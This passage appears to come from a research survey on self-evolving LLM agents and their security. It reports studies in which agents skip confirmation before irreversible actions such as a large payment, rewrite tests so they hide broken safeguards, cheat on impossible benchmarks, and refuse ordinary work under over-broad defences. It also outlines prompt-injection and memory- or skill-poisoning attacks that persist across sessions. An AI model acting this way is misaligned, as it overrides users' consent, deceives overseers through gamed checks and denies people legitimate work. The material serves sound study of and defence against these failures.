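The largest difference on any benchmark was 3.1 points. No evolver was best on every benchmark, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, came first on SkillsBench. In one SkillsBench task, Opus 4.6 as the agent failed to filter out certain events. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill with the same five steps, and the agent could solve the task with either one.

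The choice of evolver may still matter. The differences between evolvers are small partly because the gains are small, and on MCP-Atlas the best evolver achieved six times the gain of the worst. Jin and colleagues also found that a stronger writer helped one skill-evolution method and hurt another.

The choice of agent mattered more. On SWE-bench, mid-strength models gained most. Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points and GPT-OSS-120B gained 15.8, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which started at 66% or higher, gained less than 3. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-OSS-120B gained most, with 7.0 points. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, gained little on either benchmark. Even when it opened a skill, it followed its instructions in only 14% of runs, compared with 76% for Opus.

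The pattern is less clear on SkillsBench, where Haiku gained 15.1 points and Qwen3-235B only 1.1, although both started at around 5%. Lin and colleagues report each agent's best result across three evolvers, which makes the gains look larger. Qwen3-235B's 1.1-point gain came from one evolver, and the other two lowered its score.

### Where the gains are best supported

Qwen3-235B's gain on SWE-bench is much more convincing. All seven evolvers raised its success rate over 500 tasks, from 20.7% to between 35.0% and 40.0%. The agent attempted each task before the evolver learned from it, so a lucky choice on the test tasks can't explain the result. The early tasks ran with little or no accumulated advice, so the average may understate the final harness's performance. But the experiment didn't include a neutral note or a search without traces as controls, so we can't tell how much of the gain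 came from the agent's experience. SWE-bench also has faulty tests, which make the exact figures less reliable.

GEPA's prompts did well on held-out tasks, and GEPA used about as many rollouts as its main competitor. The case for evolved skills is weaker, since a few human-written lines often did as well or better.

Most of the negative results come from small open models or from a benchmark that strong models nearly solve, so they don't rule out larger gains for frontier models on harder tasks. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) tests frontier models on chess, Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. The models stay frozen but revise their own stored files over repeated rounds, then play held-out games from a fresh context. Some models learn from experience far more efficiently than others, so a failure with one model is weak evidence about the rest.

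A larger budget may help too. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 spent 24, 36 or 48 hours improving harnesses, with up to 20 rounds. Both models' overall scores rose with each increase in the budget. Wang and colleagues saw no such benefit on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks when they increased the number of rounds from five to ten, but those tasks left less room for improvement.

A gain on one set of tasks can also come with a loss on another. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent improved itself without seeing its benchmark scores. When its goal was general improvement, a harness update raised its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 65.2% to 73.2% but lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA's factual questions from 82.0% to 77.2%. When its goal was better factual knowledge, its SimpleQA accuracy rose to 88.0%, but its science accuracy fell to 53.0%, a loss that testing only factual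 knowledge would have missed.

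## What do these methods optimise, and why has it seldom been security?

In *RSI-Env*, an agent's science score fell when it tried to improve its factual knowledge, because nothing in its goal protected that score. Most self-evolving agents have goals that don't protect security either. If the gate doesn't measure security, it can accept changes that make the agent easier to attack.

### What each method keeps

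The methods edit different parts of the harness and learn from different evidence, but their rules for keeping a change are much alike:

| Method | What it edits | What it learns from | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompts | Traces, scores and written feedback | Task score on a minibatch, then on validation tasks |
| ACE | A list of lessons | Traces, errors and sometimes correct answers | No test in advance; counters record whether a lesson helped |
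| SkillOpt | A skill document | Successful and failed traces | A higher score on validation tasks |
| AFlow | The order of model calls | Logs of answers and the effects of earlier changes | Average score on validation tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | A failed task and its test results | Whether the agent can still edit code, then its task score |
| Meta-Harness | Another agent's harness code | Code, scores and raw traces of earlier versions | Task score |

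Some methods also take cost into account. PACE, for example, rejects an edit that takes the agent over a cost limit. None of these rules tests the agent against an attack.

Gao and colleagues put the same priority into their formal definition. A self-evolving strategy f should maximise the agent's total utility over a sequence of tasks:

max over f of Σ_j U(Π_j, T_j)

Π_j is the agent at the time it starts task T_j, and U is its score on that task. They allow U to include other performance measures, such as robustness, so a security objective would fit the definition but isn't required. They also list safety among the things to evaluate. Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents as systems that turn experience into accumulated capability gains, and discuss safety mainly alongside the open problems.

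Three security papers make the claim more directly. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states that GEPA, Meta-Harness and similar optimisers target task performance or cost, not behaviour under attack. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion about GEPA, Meta Agent Search, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Voyager and SkillOpt. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) extends it to methods that revise an agent's memories, workflows or rules.

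All three teams were introducing their own security methods, so they had a reason to emphasise the gap. But the acceptance rules in the table, which come from the methods' own papers, support their claim. None of the teams counted methods systematically, so "nearly always" is based on well-known examples.

### The usual benchmarks contain few attacks

A loop can only maximise what it can score. Benchmarks such as AppWorld, HotpotQA and SWE-bench supply an answer or a test for every task, but they don't include an attacker.

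AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against indirect prompt injection, dates from 2024, so researchers could have added attacks to their loops. But this would have made each evaluation more expensive. In one set of tests, Li and colleagues used 30 ordinary tasks and 70 attacks for each type of work. A gate that uses both needs more than three times as many runs as one that uses only the ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues say that running every candidate on a full set of long attack tasks would be prohibitively expensive.

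The cost is therefore documented, but it is an inference that cost kept earlier researchers from including security. Some may not have considered it.

### A run can succeed and still be a security failure

Suppose a receipt uploaded to the online shop contains a hidden instruction to attach the shop's internal fraud rules to the reply. The agent refunds the right amount but also attaches the rules. The verifier compares only the refund with the staff's decision, so it marks the run as a success.

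This can do more than hide the problem. SkillOpt reads successful traces to find out what a skill should preserve, so it might treat the attachment as part of a good procedure. (This is a possible consequence of the design, not something its developers reported.)

Good evidence shows the same problem in code, where an agent can make the mistake without an attacker present. Guo and colleagues cite a test in which an agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, wrote working code for 57% of real feature requests. The code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the requests, so about four out of five working solutions had a vulnerability. People don't always catch these mistakes afterwards. In another study Guo and colleagues cite, 58.2% of the code changes that agents submitted to popular GitHub projects received no explicit review.

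Guo and colleagues argue that vulnerable code passes its functional tests, so a self-evolution method that looks for failed tasks rarely finds anything to correct.

Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that an agent often completes its task and carries out an attack in the same run. They planted malicious entries in an agent's memory and then gave it ordinary tasks. Without added defences, the agent completed 57.8% of the tasks, and the attack succeeded 63.9% of the time. These figures add up to 121.7%, so if they cover the same runs, the agent did both in at least 21.7% of them.

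### An average gives rare attacks little weight

Most self-evolution methods look for the harness with the best average score. Someone worried about a determined attacker would instead look for the harness H that does best against the worst attack:

max over H of min over a of R(a; H)

Here a is an attack, and R is the probability that the harness resists it. Suppose a harness always resists nine kinds of attack and never resists a tenth. Its average resistance is 90%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth kind will succeed every time.

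Repeated attempts make this worse. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. Real attempts on the same agent are seldom independent, so the actual figure will usually be lower.

Suppose the gate uses an average score, and the shop's evolver proposes that the agent follow any instructions in uploaded documents. Some customers write useful instructions there, such as which of two items they are returning. The change raises success on ordinary requests from 70% to 73%, but also raises the attack success rate from 5% to 40%.

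A gate that measures only task success accepts the change. Even PACE's two-point margin wouldn't stop it.

Adding attacks to the test set doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 1% of the runs contain an attack, and the agent gets a point for resisting each one. The average before the change is

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.7025

and after the change it is

0.99 × 0.73 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.7287

The average rises even though attacks now succeed eight times as often. The average would fall only if attacks made up more than about 7.9% of the runs.

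Other scores lead to the opposite decision:

| Score | Before | After | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.70 | 0.73 | Accept |
| Average with 1% attacks | 0.7025 | 0.7287 | Accept |
| Task success plus resistance | 1.65 | 1.33 | Reject |
| Attack success rate, with a limit of 10% | 5% | 40% | Reject |
| Value of 1,000 runs | $3,435 | $3,373.50 | Reject |

The last row assumes that a correct decision on an ordinary request saves the shop $5 and a successful attack costs it $60. Per 1,000 runs, the change adds about 30 correct decisions, worth $148.50, and 3.5 successful attacks, which cost $210. The change would be worth making if a successful attack cost less than about $42. An average can therefore be a suitable measure, but only if it reflects how much damage an attack does.

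The documented objectives of self-evolution methods are averages. Agrawal and colleagues, who developed GEPA, distinguish average scores from worst-case robustness. But this difference can't fully explain why security has been neglected, because security researchers also report average attack success rates, which a self-evolution loop could optimise.

### Attackers respond to defences

An ordinary task remains a useful test from one round to the next. If the returns agent counts thirty days from the wrong date, the same request can test for that mistake in every later round. An attack is a less reliable test because attackers can change it once they have seen the defence.

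Ruan and colleagues point out that the failures a defence has to handle change over time. They cite earlier work in which attackers tailored their methods to each of eight defences against indirect prompt injection and broke all eight. A harness that resists a fixed set of attacks may recognise only those attacks.

Ordinary tasks change too, for example when the shop starts selling a new product. But attackers, unlike customers, look for requests that the agent will get wrong. There may also be more attackers if their attacks often succeed. If word spread that 40% of malicious receipts worked, the share of attacked runs would probably rise above 1%.

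There is strong evidence that attackers adapt, which makes a lasting security gain harder to demonstrate. It is less clear that this discouraged researchers from making security an objective.

### Blocking everything looks secure

Scoring agents only on resistance to attacks would favour a returns agent that refuses every refund. Guo and colleagues describe the same problem in code, where a program that rejects all input passes its security tests. When Li and colleagues used Meta-Harness to optimise safety, it scored 47.3 on held-out tasks, against 61.9 for their own search. They think the score it optimised rewarded broad refusals and rules that matched superficial features of known attacks.

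Security researchers therefore include usefulness in the objective, but they do so in different ways:

- Ruan and colleagues add a safety score to a utility score, with a weight that sets how much utility matters.
- Li and colleagues subtract the attack success rate from utility. This ranks harnesses exactly as an equal-weight sum of utility and resistance does.
- Guo and colleagues count only code that both works and passes its security tests. They also require the agent's rate of working code to stay within three points of its original level.

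A sum of task success and attack resistance can still favour an agent that refuses everything. Suppose a weak agent succeeds on 35% of tasks and resists 60% of attacks, for a total of 0.95. If it refuses everything, its task success falls to zero and its resistance rises to 100%, so its total rises to 1.00. Requiring a minimum level of task success, as Guo and colleagues' objective does, would prevent this.

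It also matters whether researchers measure utility with or without an attack. In one of Ruan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 rewrote the defences of the agent with the contaminated memory. The attack success rate fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, and success on ordinary tasks with no attack rose from 88.1% to 94.9%. But when an attack was present, the agent completed only 7.2% of its users' tasks, down from 57.8%. An attacker would find it harder to take control of the agent but could still stop it from working.

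The difficulty of writing a good security objective is well documented. Whether it put earlier researchers off is again a matter of inference.

### Developers may get more credit for capability

Developers can see a three-point gain in task success by running the benchmark, but they won't see a rise in attack success from 5% to 40% unless they also run attacks. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard, for example, ranks agents by the tasks they complete, so a developer who gave up three points for better security would rank lower.

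This explanation is an inference from how people report results, and it has the least direct evidence. Companies that lose money to attacks have a reason to care about security, and security researchers get credit for finding weaknesses. But designers of general self-evolution methods mostly compare their methods on task benchmarks.

### Early exceptions

One exception before the security papers of 2026 was PUPA, the privacy task among GEPA's original six benchmarks. In PUPA, one module rewrites the user's request before sending it to an outside model, and another turns that model's reply into an answer. The score combines answer quality with how much personal information leaked, and the written feedback gives both parts separately.

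On a benchmark that measures privacy, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score from 80.8 to 91.9, compared with 86.7 for reinforcement learning, and raised GPT-4.1 mini's from 78.6 to 94.5. Agrawal and colleagues didn't have to change GEPA to include privacy, because the benchmark already measured it. This gives some support to the idea that researchers optimise what their benchmarks measure.

But PUPA has no attacker. The agent might reveal an address because it copies too much of the request, not because someone tricked it. The score also combines leakage with answer quality, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from improving each.

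Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for prompts that made a model do worse. The prompts could add irrelevant information, but they couldn't contradict the task or leave out anything needed to solve it. GEPA searched on AIME maths problems from 2022 to 2024 and produced one prompt to use with every question. On the 2025 problems, this prompt lowered GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 76% to 10%.

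The prompt mixed unrelated trivia with a strict rule about answer format. The model usually copied a placeholder from the rule instead of filling in its answer. Neither the trivia nor the rule was malicious, so this is closer to a robustness test than to an attack with its own goal. Agrawal and colleagues suggest collecting such prompts as reusable stress tests. The experiment shows that the same optimiser can search for weaknesses if someone reverses the reward, but it didn't produce a more secure agent.

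Some self-evolving agents do security work without being optimised for their own security. SelfOp, which Guo and colleagues mention, improves an agent's instructions and skills for reproducing known vulnerabilities. Its objective is still task success, so an agent could become excellent at this task and remain easy to trick.

*AgentBreeder* (2025) is a clearer exception. Like Meta Agent Search, it searches for ways to combine several model calls into an agent, but it scores each design on both capability and safety. Its "blue" version looks for designs that do well on both, while its "red" version looks for capable but unsafe ones, to find out what dangers a search could produce. The safety tests used openly harmful requests, so they didn't measure whether an agent would resist instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output.

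## Can learning from ordinary tasks make an agent less secure?

Learning can make an agent less secure in two ways. The agent can drift, becoming less careful as it learns from ordinary work, even when nobody is attacking it. An attacker can also exploit the agent's ability to learn by planting harmful content in the memories or skills it will use later. The two can combine, because an agent that has drifted may be easier for an attacker to trick.

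### A true lesson in the wrong place

Suppose staff at the online shop often ask the returns agent to read a supplier's document and follow its instructions, such as changing a product's return address. The agent does so, and the staff thank it. The evolver reads these traces and stores the lesson that the agent should act on instructions in documents without asking, because this pleases the user.

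The lesson is true of every past task, but it leaves out that the staff were pleased because they had asked for those changes. The evolver could hardly have noticed this, since staff had asked every time and no trace showed what should happen when they hadn't. Then a customer uploads a receipt with a hidden instruction to send the refund to a different account. The staff member has only asked the agent to check the receipt, but an agent that applies the lesson will follow the hidden instruction.

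Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, describe this kind of mistake in terms of scope. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the agent's history H justifies a behaviour, and sc(m) the situations that its written memory m covers. The memory is too broad if

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

which means that it covers at least one situation that the history doesn't justify. Suppose staff want the agent to act on 90% of the documents that contain instructions. An agent that follows the broad lesson to the letter will act without permission on the other 10%. If the lesson had kept its condition, the same agent would never do so.

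But better wording can't prevent every such mistake, because an agent can also overgeneralise when it reads a memory, even an exact transcript of an earlier session.

### Drift when nobody is attacking

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked for it in models, memories, tools and workflows. Their model-training results come from models whose weights changed, so those results aren't evidence about agents whose models stay fixed.

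In a test of memory, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its traces. It was then asked to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another test, Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past interactions, including how well each had gone. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good feedback before but went against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a customer-service agent might offer refunds nobody requested because customers in its records had been happy when they got refunds. The researchers wrote these records by hand to bring out the problem,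 so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often it occurs in practice. They report similar results with records from simulated conversations.

Agents that wrote and reused their own tools produced potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. Agents often write insecure code anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of this evolution caused, but storing a tool carries its flaws into later tasks. Shao and colleagues also report misevolution in workflows, which they tested with AFlow.

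The coding agent with strategies had a longer prompt than the one without, which might by itself make a model less careful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, using Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank, and then received openly harmful requests. With Agent Workflow Memory, all seven models carried out more of these requests on all three benchmarks.

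For the control, Zhao and colleagues removed the stored experience and made the system instructions longer by the same amount. These are the percentages of harmful web-browsing requests that the agents carried out, with ReasoningBank as the learning method:

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
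| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length therefore explains little of the rise. The control doesn't show which part of the experience causes it, because extra instructions differ from past tasks in more than one way.

Zhao and colleagues also read cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved stored routines, such as opening a cupboard and putting an object inside, which an agent can apply just as easily to a harmful request. But in 18% to 39% of the cases on the household benchmark, the agent had looked safe before only because it failed to write its actions in the right format, and the stored examples corrected the format.

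Memories of refusing harmful tasks made the agent safer but less successful at ordinary tasks. Memories of completing harmful tasks made it less safe than harmless experience alone did.

### When the user says not to ask

Liang and colleagues tested newer models on a more everyday lesson. During a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, an agent asked for confirmation. The user said there was no need to ask, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions.

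In a new session, the agent loaded the note and received a task with much higher stakes. If it looked into the task, it would find a reason to check with the user before acting. The table shows how often, across 100 such tasks from everyday life, agents went ahead without checking. The tasks covered areas like finance, housing and education. "Transcript" means the agent saw the original conversation instead of its note.

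| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

In one task, the agent had to apply the settings for a month-end payment run, which would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 went ahead in none of ten attempts without a memory, but in all ten when it had a note from an earlier task that involved deleting some benchmark results.

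An automated judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. One user reply, "you don't need to keep asking me", does sound like a standing preference. But the agents also had instructions to be careful with irreversible actions, and the notes made them skip checks that they could have run without bothering anyone.

The length of the notes probably isn't the cause either, because a transcript is normally longer than a note about it but usually did less harm. But the high-stakes tasks were simulated and designed to expose this failure, so the percentages don't measure how often it happens to real users.

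Wording notes more narrowly gave little protection. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each memory with its scope, and having the software ask the user before it relies on an old preference to take an irreversible action. They haven't tested either idea.

Another of their experiments concerns code security. Agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated tests, where changing the test was the right fix. They were then given 50 correct tests that failed because a safeguard was broken. For example, one permission check gave administrator rights to an unknown type of user. In 82% of attempts with its notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without them. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 41% and 5%. A verifier that only checks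 whether the tests pass would count these as successes.

A gate can also reject lessons that make an agent more cautious. When Mitra and Saluja screened lessons for their customer-service agent, they rejected four that made it more likely to ask or confirm again, because each did harm in at least one type of case. That may have been the right decision for those tasks, since needless questions are a fault. But if a gate doesn't test risky situations, its results won't show the benefit of a lesson that only helps in them.

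### How thanks can teach an agent to obey strangers

In all the experiments so far, the danger came from a harmful request or the agent's own carelessness. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether learning from ordinary tasks also makes an agent more vulnerable to indirect prompt injection.

They used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that reads files and messages and acts for its user. Two frameworks let it learn from user feedback. OpenClaw-RL retrains the model's weights, so its results (average rises of 3.0 to 39.3 points in attack success) concern a different kind of agent from the ones here. MetaClaw keeps the model frozen and writes skills, and its experiment had three steps:

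1. **Test the original agent.** The user asks it to read or summarise a file, an email or a chat post. A third party has added an instruction to do something else, such as creating a file, messaging a colleague or adding someone to a channel. Each of five tasks has 40 test items, and a program checks the state of the files and simulated services to see whether the agent did the extra action.
2. **Let it learn.** In 12 conversations per task, the user asks the agent to read similar content and also to carry out the task described in it. The user thanks the agent when it has done everything and otherwise points out what is missing. After each conversation, GPT-5.2 writes up to three skills. The attacker has no influence on this step.
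3. **Test it again.** The agent faces the same 40 items per task, with its new skills fixed.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the learning material in three different orders. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the five tasks:

| Model | Before learning | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3 | 19.2 | 39.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7 | 53.5 | 9.0 | 25.8 |
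| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0 | 38.5 | 34.0 | 50.5 |
| Inkling-Small | 2.2 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 39.2 |

The rate rose in all 12 comparisons, which is good evidence that the effect is real, but its size is much less certain. The paper's headline range of 14.0 to 48.8 points comes from the first order. The 48.8-point rise was for GPT-OSS-120B, whose rate rose by only 4.3 points with the second order. GPT-5.2 also wrote a new set of skills for each order, so random variation in those skills may matter as much as the order itself.

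The user might not notice anything wrong. In the email task with the first order, GPT-OSS-20B went from delivering the requested summary in 44.2% of conversations to 97.5%, but in 62.5% of conversations it also added a colleague to a channel without permission. As with the shop's fraud rules, a gate that checked only the summary would have approved the change.

The lessons also carried over to more dangerous actions. After learning to add colleagues to ordinary channels, an agent added an outsider to a confidential one in all six attempts, while the original agent never did.

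### Testing the cause

Wang and colleagues call the problem "authorization conflation". The agent learns to do what the content asks, when it should have learned to do so only if the user wants it. To test this explanation, they varied what Qwen3.8-27B learned from on the task that involves creating a file:

| What the agent learned from | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Requests to carry out the task in a file, with thanks for doing it | 35.8 |
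| The same requests, with criticism for doing it | 0.0 |
| Requests only to read files that contain no task | 0.0 |
| Thanked requests, plus reading files that contain no task | 35.0 |
| Thanked requests, plus reading files that do contain a task, with thanks for leaving it alone | 5.8 |

In the fourth row, skills from plain reading did no damage, so adding skills to the prompt isn't harmful in itself. The method in the last row comes close to a remedy. The agent still learned from being thanked for carrying out tasks, but it also saw cases where nobody had asked it to act and the right response was to do nothing. The shop's traces may contain few such cases, so its developers would probably have to create them.

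These figures come from one skill library per condition, and libraries vary a lot. In the main experiment, the three orders gave this model attack success rates of 0%, 95% and 62.5% on the same type of task. So I trust the pattern across all six rows more than the exact difference between 35.0 and 5.8.

Wang and colleagues also tried an existing defence that puts markers around everything tools return and instructs the model not to act on the marked text unless the user has asked it to. For one agent with evolved skills, this lowered the attack success rate from 97.5% to 47.5%, and the agent still did everything the user requested. The original agent's rate was 0% with or without the markers, so the defence reversed only about half of the increase that came with learning.

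### Agents that stayed careful

Learning didn't weaken every agent. Wang and colleagues found that four of their 60 skill libraries contained a rule to ask the user before acting on an instruction in a file or message. With these four libraries, the agent carried out none of the injected tasks and still completed at least 94.4% of the tasks the user requested. This result is better than the one Zhao and colleagues got from memories of refusals, probably because the rule depends on who made the request. An agent that has mostly learned to refuse may also turn down its own user.

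The rule has to be in the skill's step-by-step procedure, though. Three other skills mentioned the user's permission in the line that describes when to use them, but their steps didn't check for it. The agent followed those steps even when it had no permission.

Claude Fable 5 also changed little in Liang and colleagues' tests. When it had its notes, it hid broken safeguards in 5% of attempts, partly because a separate safety filter ended 39% of those attempts early. Excluding the attempts that the filter ended, the rate is 8.7%.

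The evidence is mixed on whether better models avoid this problem. Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from honest test repairs raised cheating by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 for the stronger Opus 4.8 (from 29% to 74%), but Fable 5 went only from 18% to 19%. Wang and colleagues tested prompt injection on four open models, so we don't know how far thanks would weaken the strongest closed models.

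### How an attack outlives its session

If an agent doesn't learn, an injected instruction normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, explain how self-evolution can make the effect permanent. In the online shop, it could happen like this:

1. A customer uploads a receipt with hidden text that contains a false rule about refunds.
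2. The agent handles the return, and the hidden text becomes part of the trace.
3. The evolver takes the false rule for a useful lesson and proposes adding it to the agent's memory or to a skill.
4. The gate compares scores on ordinary requests, finds no loss, and accepts the change.
5. In later sessions, the agent loads the rule and applies it to other customers' returns.

By then the attacker no longer needs access to the shop, and deleting the receipt won't remove the rule. The rule has also moved to a more trusted place. MetaClaw, for example, puts skills in the system prompt, outside the markers around tool outputs. If the rule affects how the agent handles later tasks, the evolver may also learn similar rules from the traces of those tasks.

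Lin and colleagues tested the first part of this process on Hermes, an open-source agent framework with built-in self-evolution. The harmful content persisted in all 40 attack scenarios they tried, and the framework's security scanner blocked only one. Blocked content shouldn't persist, so the two figures may come from separate checks. Results may differ on other frameworks.

Storing malicious content doesn't necessarily cause harm, because the agent might never retrieve it or might ignore it. But in Ruan and colleagues' test, which started with malicious entries already in memory, most attacks on the undefended agent succeeded. Together, the two studies show that each step can work, but we can't multiply their success rates to estimate the overall risk because they tested different agents and attacks.

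An agent can also pick up harmful tools or skills from outside. Shao and colleagues offered agents tools that looked useful but contained malicious code, and the agents failed to recognise and reject them nearly 93% of the time. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may reject such tools more often.

Wang and colleagues list several recent attacks that work through the agent's own experiences, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to its memory. MemoryGraft (2025) plants experiences that the agent reuses in later tasks, and SkillJack (2026) turns poisoned experiences into lasting skills. In EvoBreak (2026), the attacker picks a series of tasks that are each harmless but together teach the agent something harmful. A filter that inspects one memory at a time would have trouble catching EvoBreak or ordinary drift, because no single entry has to look malicious.

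If the shop keeps old versions of its harness, the developers can restore one from before the attack. But they first have to discover the attack and work out when it happened, and they will lose every useful lesson the agent has learned since then.

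## What happens when security becomes the objective?

A self-evolving agent can learn from successful attacks the same way it learns from failed tasks. The evolver reads the trace of an attack, works out why it succeeded, and edits the harness. Ruan and colleagues built HARD (Harness-based Autonomous Runtime Defense Evolution), published in August 2026, on this idea. HARD changes only the agent's defences and keeps its model frozen.

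### How HARD repairs a defence

HARD treats the harness as two functions, one on each side of the model:

c_t = φ(τ_t, ρ)

y_t ~ M(c_t)

a_t = ψ(y_t, τ_t, ρ)

Here τ_t is the task history up to step t, and ρ is the agent's stored memory and skills. The function φ turns these into c_t, the text that the model M sees. The model replies with y_t, and the function ψ turns this reply into an action a_t. At this stage, ψ can allow a proposed action, change it, block it or request confirmation.

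In the online shop, a defence in φ could be a policy that the model must always treat text in a customer's receipt as information, not as instructions. A defence in ψ could be a rule that blocks refunds to any account except the one that paid.

HARD looks for the harness with the highest expected value of a safety score plus a weighted utility score:

J_safe + λ × J_util

Each round of evolution has five steps:

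1. The agent attempts a set of tasks that contain attacks, and a separate model judges each run.
2. The software collects the runs in which the attack succeeded.
3. A router, also a language model, reads each trace and decides which defence to repair. It chooses the action rules if the trace contains a dangerous action that a rule could recognise without blocking ordinary work. Otherwise, or if its confidence in an action rule is below 0.55, it chooses the policy.
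4. Two evolvers make the repairs, reading up to eight failures at a time. One rewrites the whole policy and tries to merge related rules. The other finds the tool call that did the damage and adds a rule against it.
5. The changes take effect immediately, and the next round starts.

Usefulness has less influence on this loop than the formula suggests. Step 2 collects only successful attacks, so a defence that blocks a legitimate refund never counts as a failure. The evolvers are instructed to preserve legitimate uses, but no gate checks whether they did before the changes take effect.

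This may explain why the agent, when under attack, completed only 7.2% of its users' tasks with GPT-5.5's defences, compared with 85.3% with Claude Opus 4.6's and 74.1% with Qwen3.7-Max's.

### What HARD gained

The tests used AgentCanary, a benchmark in which agents work in real software environments, plus some harmful requests from another dataset. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and GLM-5.2 wrote the defences. Ruan and colleagues evolved a separate defence for each of four threats, using about half of the tasks for evolution and the rest for the final test.

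The paper's main text and its results table give different attack success rates for HARD:

| Threat | No added defence | Best handcrafted defence | HARD, main text | HARD, results table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3 | 36.1 | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Instructions hidden in content | 20.5 | 19.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9 | 36.5 | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| Poisoned skill | 60.5 | 39.5 | 10.2 | 7.4 |

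The difference may arise because the main text reports averages over four runs, while an appendix refers to a single run. HARD has the lowest rate for every threat in both versions. In the main text, the three handcrafted defences have rates between 13% and 66%.

Benign utility was 91.9% to 95.0% according to the main text, about the same as without the defence. The test used only 25 tasks, too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

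Utility under attack rose with poisoned memories (from 57.8% to 85.9%) and poisoned skills (from 49.3% to 95.1%), because the agent no longer abandoned the user's task to follow the attacker. With hidden instructions, the threat in the shop's receipt example, utility fell from 24.2% to 17.8%. HARD stopped nearly all of these attacks, but the agent still usually failed to complete the user's task.

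### Judging intentions and checking actions

Policies and action rules fail in different ways. In one test, a user asked the agent to look for programs with special privileges and called this a security audit. After one round of evolution, an action rule blocked the search. The policy evolver learned from the same failure but wrote an exception for authorised audits, and the agent accepted the user's claim that the audit was authorised.

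In another test, the user asked for a software package that would steal login details. This time the policy led the agent to refuse, but the action rule missed the harmful code because its pattern was too specific.

HARD did best overall against the four fixed threats when it used both defences, the policy and the action rules. But when attackers spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns, the attack success rate was 12.1% with both and 4.8% with the policy alone. Ruan and colleagues think the action rules handled failures that could otherwise have been used to make the policy more general.

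Action rules alone did worst. In this test, the set grew to 97 rules in five rounds and cut attack success from 36.6% to 23.2% on the tasks used to develop them. On new tasks, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 30.9% without evolution.

Action checks worked better in EvoSafeHarness, Li and colleagues' method, probably because many of these checks compare an action with the user's request. In one finance test, a hidden instruction changed an order to buy shares into an order to sell them. The harness didn't detect the instruction, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

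EvoSafeHarness searches for a policy and its enforcement code together, and can rewrite either one completely. Li and colleagues ran it separately for five models on three kinds of work (files, finance and telecoms), which produced 15 harnesses. All 15 check the agent's actions. Only two also search incoming text for hidden instructions, and both protect Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hardest of the five models to trick. A copy of the agent's own model reads the text, so it probably can't recognise an attack that the agent can't.

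On held-out tasks, these harnesses lowered the success rate of harmful user requests from 50.9% to 12.6%, and that of hidden instructions from 40.4% to 7.4%. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. A handcrafted defence called Progent was about as secure, but agents using it completed only 56.4% of ordinary tasks.

Of the 105 attacks that still succeeded, 57 were in work with files, and most of those were harmful requests from the user. The harnesses made no difference to three types of attack in which the action itself looked legitimate. For example, the agent might email the right client, but with a scam in the message. These scams succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts both with and without the evolved harness.

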